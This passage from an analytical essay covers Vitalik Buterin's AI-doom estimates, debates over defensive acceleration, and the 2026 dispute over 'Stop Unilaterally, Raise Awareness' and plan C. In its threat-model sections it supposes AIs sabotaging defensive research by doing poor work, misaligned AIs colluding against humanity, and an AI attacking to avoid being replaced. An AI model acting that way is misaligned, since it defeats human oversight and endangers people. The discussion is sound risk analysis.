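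Several developments might have raised his estimate. He had lowered it in 2024 mainly because AI progress was slow, and progress had since sped up. In January he had written that military use of AI was advancing rapidly and that powerful actors were pursuing their own interests more openly. But neither of his 2025 essays connects these developments to a probability.

Two weeks after the episode, according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of the Catastrophic Potential of Superintelligent AI* (2025), he wrote that humanity is not good enough at aligning global values to ensure that superintelligence benefits everyone. By that standard, a superintelligence that benefits only some people would be a failure even if nobody died and humans stayed in charge, so his worries that summer were broader than the usual meanings of P(doom).

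### Can defence hold if there is only one try?

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin had described progress as one version of civilisation's technology causing a problem and the next version fixing it. This worked for smog and the ozone layer because people had years to respond. It would fail if the first hostile superintelligence killed everyone, because nobody would be left to build the next version.

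Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, added under Kokotajlo's repost that although Buterin had shown how to blunt each weapon in the scenario, a superintelligence would probably choose something better than any plan people can think of. He also pointed out that AIs would be developing the defensive technology in this world, and could decline to invent a device that threatened their plans or produce a poor version of it.

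Davidson thought people might catch that kind of sabotage. Human experts could list the 50 most promising defences themselves and compare their list with the AI's, and a glaring omission would look suspicious. Kokotajlo argued that outside experts could just as easily list ten things OpenAI should do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and that the company would quite possibly be doing none of them. He thought people still wouldn't agree that this proved bad intent, and nothing would happen. He expected employees to have the same trouble with an AI that funded plenty of impressive defensive projects but neglected the few that mattered.

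Shapira is even more pessimistic. At a conference in June 2026 he argued that godlike artificial superintelligence (ASI) is coming soon, that people won't align the first such systems, and that "even with aligned ASI, the equilibrium is lethal". If he is right about the last claim, d/acc fails even if engineers solve alignment, because Buterin is counting on a stable balance in which protection is easier than attack.

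The best reply on Buterin's side is that the attacker may also get only one try. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI values complete control at 100, a failed attack at 0 and its present position at 90. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 90%. Defenders can therefore deter it without being invulnerable, as long as they keep its chance of failure above 10%. This is why Buterin cares so much about attacks that partly fail.

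With the same numbers, deterrence can also fail. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month might value its present position at only 20, and would attack even with a 21% chance of success. A secure AI whose lead is growing can wait until its chance rises above 90%. Kokotajlo's point about France also matters here, because a failed first strike would not be a defeat for an AI that could still win the war with its robot army.

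Having several superintelligences helps only if they don't unite. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, feared that misaligned AIs would join forces against humanity and split the gains. Davidson replied that any one of them could inform on the others in return for a reward from humans, who have courts and contracts to make their promises credible. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought such a deal would be worthless because humans could not enforce it once the AI no longer needed them.

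Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree less than this exchange suggests. Buterin acknowledges that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. He concludes that people should spread the technology enough to keep a balance of power, and that both hostility to open source and the race to beat China are becoming more dangerous. He still wants to slow superintelligence down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, because he thinks it would be less risky if it arrived in ten years rather than three. Kokotajlo agrees about open source, and agrees that building one dominant AI is not the only path. But he insists that the most powerful AIs at any given time must be aligned, just as societies hunt down murderers because they can't give everyone body armour.

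Kokotajlo has the stronger case within his own scenario, where no independent and trustworthy AI is close to the lead. Buterin has shown that this case depends mostly on that condition, and that governments and companies can influence whether it comes true. Kokotajlo challenged him to write a short alternative scenario showing who builds the defences, when, and how the misaligned AIs fail to stop them. That would be a good test, because the order of events is the weakest part of Buterin's argument.

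### Is 12% really higher than 10%?

Odds give a better sense of these changes than percentage points do. A probability of 10% is odds of 10 to 90, or 0.111, and 12% is odds of 12 to 88, or 0.136, which is 1.23 times as high. By Bayes' rule, someone should move from 10% to 12% after seeing weak evidence, only 1.23 times as likely in a world heading for doom as in one that is not.

| Change | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by |
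|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | 0.111 | 0.136 | 1.23 |
| 8.5% to 12% | 0.093 | 0.136 | 1.47 |
| 3% to 8% | 0.031 | 0.087 | 2.81 |

The last row is an example from Doom Debates, where Shapira and a guest, Liam Robins, discussed in July 2025 why going from 3% to 8% is "actually huge". By that standard, both of Buterin's changes are modest.

They are also smaller than the effect of asking a different question. In the survey Buterin cited in 2023, the median answer was 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about failing to control AI, even though the second described a narrower event. The odds at 10% are 2.1 times the odds at 5%. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave about 20% for an AI takeover but about 50% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, so his odds of doom differ three- or fourfold depending on which event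 the word refers to.

Buterin's three figures have this problem too. The first two came with loose descriptions of the event, and the third circulates with no definition. "Around" 10% could easily include 12%, so he may not have changed his mind between the first and last figures. Rounding is a less plausible explanation for the rise from 8 or 9%, but a slightly broader definition of doom would be enough to produce it. The figures are therefore poor evidence of a trend, though they are good evidence that his estimate stayed near 10% for almost two years.

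### Should anyone state such numbers?

Some critics think people should not give these numbers at all. A figure like 12% looks like a measurement, but nobody has experience of superintelligence to measure. A weather forecaster who often says "12%" can check whether it rains on about 12 in 100 of those days, but Buterin has no such record to check. These critics think giving a P(doom) mainly shows that someone belongs to a group that takes AI risk seriously.

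The second digit of Buterin's 12% estimate means very little. But people who refuse to give a number still have to decide how much to sacrifice for safety, and describing the risk only in words can hide large disagreements. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the risk below 0.01%. He and Buterin could both call doom "unlikely", although their estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Rough numbers reveal that disagreement, which matters far more for policy than the difference between 10% and 12%. The case for some measures barely depends on the number. Cleaner indoor air, for instance, would be worth having even if LeCun were right, because it also protects people from ordinary diseases.

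## Statements in 2026 on slowing AI and on who should control it

Buterin does not appear to have published a new P(doom) since August 2025, so 12% is his latest known figure. In September 2026, Shapira gave a 50% chance that Bitcoin would lose at least half its value within two years because AI would undermine people's confidence in its security. Crowdfund Insider (2026) reported that Buterin took the opposite side the next day and said about 90% of his wealth was already exposed to that view. Taking the opposite side shows only that he thinks the chance is below half, and the chance of a Bitcoin crash is a poor guide to the chance of an AI takeover.

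Most of his other statements that year were about who should control AI. In March, he described in *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026) a vision he often hears from big AI companies, in which vast data centres run copies of the same system and automate everything as fast as possible. He said he understood why this makes many people uneasy. He wanted AI to be a "bicycle for the mind" and warned against a monoculture. A monoculture would also make takeover harder to prevent, because copies of one system share its flaws and are bad at catching one another's mistakes.

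### The debate with Verdon

That spring Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc founder who posts as Beff Jezos, on a podcast from a16z, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm. The firm reposted the recording on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The summary of the original a16z crypto episode, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, describes d/acc as a way to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control.

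They debated whether anyone can steer acceleration, as Buterin's programme requires. In 2023 he cited the ozone layer and cheap solar panels as evidence that it can be done. Steering AI is a harder test, because in those two cases no government or company expected to win control of the world by moving faster.

According to a16z crypto's timestamps, the participants spent about 18 minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that runs locally, and about eight on whether to slow AI down. The hosts influenced that split, but it fits Buterin's other statements that year. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (May 2026), he discussed "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom. The idea reflects his long-standing fear of a single all-powerful authority.

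### How near is superintelligence?

Buterin returned to the danger of superintelligence on 28 November in his essay *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He writes that AI is progressing rapidly, and contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the AI that had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. He doesn't give an updated P(doom), although slow progress had been his main reason for lowering it in 2024.

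Buterin describes two schools of thought about what comes next. One expects AI to keep improving without yet replacing everything people do, which would "only" be a revolution as big as the internet or the Industrial Revolution. He notes that people outside Europe learned in the nineteenth century what it was like to face industrialised opponents without industry of their own. People who expect this kind of revolution naturally want all of humanity to share the technology, and don't want a small group in one country to decide who becomes a second-class citizen.

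People in the other school think superintelligence powerful enough to destroy the world might be less than three years away. Even if it doesn't take over completely, they expect threats to computer systems, physical security, politics and public health that society needs much more time to prepare for. They are naturally horrified that people who believe this are still building superintelligence at full speed.

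Buterin reports the three-year figure as other people's belief and does not adopt it. He asks how he would approach safety if he were "more ASI-pilled", meaning more convinced that artificial superintelligence is close and decisive, so he evidently sees himself as less convinced than the people he is arguing with. He has only medium confidence in his own essay and thinks anyone with more than that about where AI is going is "totally crazy". An estimate of 12% is compatible with this view because it leaves both outcomes open, while certainty of doom and LeCun's figure of below 0.01% are not.

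Of everything in the essay, these opening remarks bear most directly on the probability of takeover. Most of the rest is about what to do, and much of it would still be valid whether that probability were 5% or 30%.

### SURA and plan C

SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Buterin defines it as the idea that people who work at a leading AI company and believe it is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave immediately and explain their concerns to the media and governments. Others also use the term for companies that stop without waiting for their competitors. Scott Alexander, the essayist who helped write *AI 2027*, argued against the idea in his post "Against SURA", published around the start of November 2026.

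Alexander does not want a race. His first choice is for everyone, governments included, to agree on a pause, and his second is for the most safety-minded companies to pause together. He wants to keep a further option open in case the world never agrees, and calls it plan C. In Buterin's summary it has four steps:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead over those that don't.
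2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, these companies pause together. There may be only one of them by then.
3. They put their full effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander. He argues that only a company that is ahead and has some market power can spend the time and money to monitor its models during training and delay when something looks wrong. He expects that if the leaders stopped now, the companies behind them would catch up and take more risks. Decker also thinks AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years, so continuing looks safer to him than to someone who fears disaster sooner. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

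Plan C gives the careful companies time for safety work only while their lead lasts. If the gap between Kimi K3 and the leader in July 2026 held, they would have four or five months. If OpenAI counted as less careful and Anthropic as careful, the gap would shrink to about six weeks or less. The cut in computing power that Buterin proposed in 2025 would last one or two years, but countries would first have to agree to it.

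### The case against plan C

Alexander is one of Buterin's intellectual heroes, and Buterin bases his objection on Alexander's essays from the 2010s. The first of the six parts of *Contra Scott on SURA* sets out the moral idea he took from them, similar to the Golden Rule, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. In "Guided by the Beauty of our Weapons", Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right. He considered violence symmetric because it works equally well for either side, and said that people who rely on symmetric weapons can win only by coincidence.

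Buterin adds an example from a Chinese podcast about Bitcoin's "block size war", a dispute over how much data each batch of transactions should hold. Both sides had sincere believers who bet everything on their ideal, and only one ideal could survive. Buterin asks whether most human conflicts look like this. If they do, someone who shows opponents no mercy because he is sure he is right may be destroying something equally worthwhile.

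The second part argues that plan C is the opposite of this ideal. Any company can believe it is the responsible one and race to get ahead of the others. Buterin compares the plan with a post by the American technology entrepreneur Suhail, which he finds openly domineering in tone. He grants that Alexander is thoughtful and trying hard to do right, but says the two plans are basically the same in practice.

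EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that if several laboratories follow plan C, Buterin expects them to start treating one another's speed or weaker safeguards as threats. That would start another race, among organisations that all say they are protecting the public. He also thinks the plan depends on uncertain assumptions: that people can align a powerful system, that they can separate its abilities from its safety, and that the leader can stay in control under great pressure. If he is right, plan C would raise the probability of takeover, though he doesn't estimate by how much.

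Alexander's supporters could answer that a lead is not a symmetric weapon, because a careful company would use it for safety work and a careless one would not. That distinction is reasonable, but outsiders have to judge a company before they can see whether it will keep its promise to pause. A company that meant to keep all the power for itself would make the same promise and behave the same way until it was time to pause.

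Buterin traces both plans to a cultural shift in San Francisco Bay Area AI circles from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he contrasts older ideals of open-source software and internet protocols that anyone could use without permission with current arguments over which company, country or elite should be in charge. He also doubts that company plans to share the wealth from AI would help most of the world, since they could mainly benefit citizens of the company's own country and give no one else an enforceable claim. In the fourth part of the essay, he attributes several smaller weaknesses in Alexander's post to the same narrow outlook.

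### What Buterin would do instead

In the fifth part of the essay, Buterin defends companies in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. American critics call some of these companies "distillation attackers" because they train their models on the answers of stronger models. Buterin finds it hard to take that insult seriously. EconoTimes reports that he thinks wider access helps defenders and is politically valuable when countries would otherwise depend on a few firms.

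Open weights help to prevent one company from dominating, but nobody can recall a published model or monitor everyone who runs it. Strong open models also shorten the leaders' head start and give them a reason to hurry, which conflicts with Buterin's wish to slow superintelligence down. His support for open weights is easier to defend if the main danger is a monopoly than if it is an AI system that nobody can control.

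He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights between several jurisdictions so that no single organisation controls the complete set. As with the chip locks he proposed in 2025, one participant could withhold something the system needs. But weights are easy to copy, so the developer could keep a full set unless other parties supervised the training from the start.

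Buterin treats SURA as one of several options for worried employees. EconoTimes reports that, for people who want less confrontation, he also suggests moving to work devoted entirely to social benefit or leaving the field with dignity.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander answered Buterin on X within days. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of the reply. He repeats that he favours win-win bargaining and accepts that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree on a pause. But he denies that people who try for a bargain and fail should press the better side to "unilaterally surrender". For example, he opposes war but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but would not ask one to disarm while its enemies stay armed.

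Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the danger of what the better side is building. He imagines a world in which firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone. One country secretly builds an arsenal to seize power by threatening extinction. A second country builds its own to make that threat before the first country can, and then disarm it. Pace asks whether a government that has stopped the first country should reward the second or punish it too.

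Both sets of comparisons assume an answer to the disputed question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careful company's superintelligence would have a 20% chance of taking over and a careless competitor's would have a 30% chance. If someone is certain to build it, the careful company should. But suppose the world has some chance of stopping altogether, and only if the careful company withdraws. Withdrawal is then safer if that chance is above one in three, because 30% × 2/3 = 20%. If the careful company's system is only slightly safer, at 27%, a chance above one in ten is enough. Alexander's view therefore holds only if the careful company has a large safety advantage or a general halt is very unlikely.

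Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is more hopeful about those prospects. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), published before Buterin's essay, he argues that quitting a major laboratory while raising the alarm "obviously works". Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September brought P(doom) to millions of people, but attracting public attention still falls far short of halting AI development. Mowshowitz also objects on principle, saying that people need an extremely good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. He notes that he and Alexander may disagree less in practice than it seems, since Alexander still supports a global pause.

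Withdrawal can also be temporary. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody follows. In Alexander's war analogy, this is closer to a temporary ceasefire than to surrender. Irving also disputes that it would be easier for a company to promise to pause only if others did, because it would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors. Even under his proposal, a company four months ahead would lose half its lead in a two-month pause that nobody joined.
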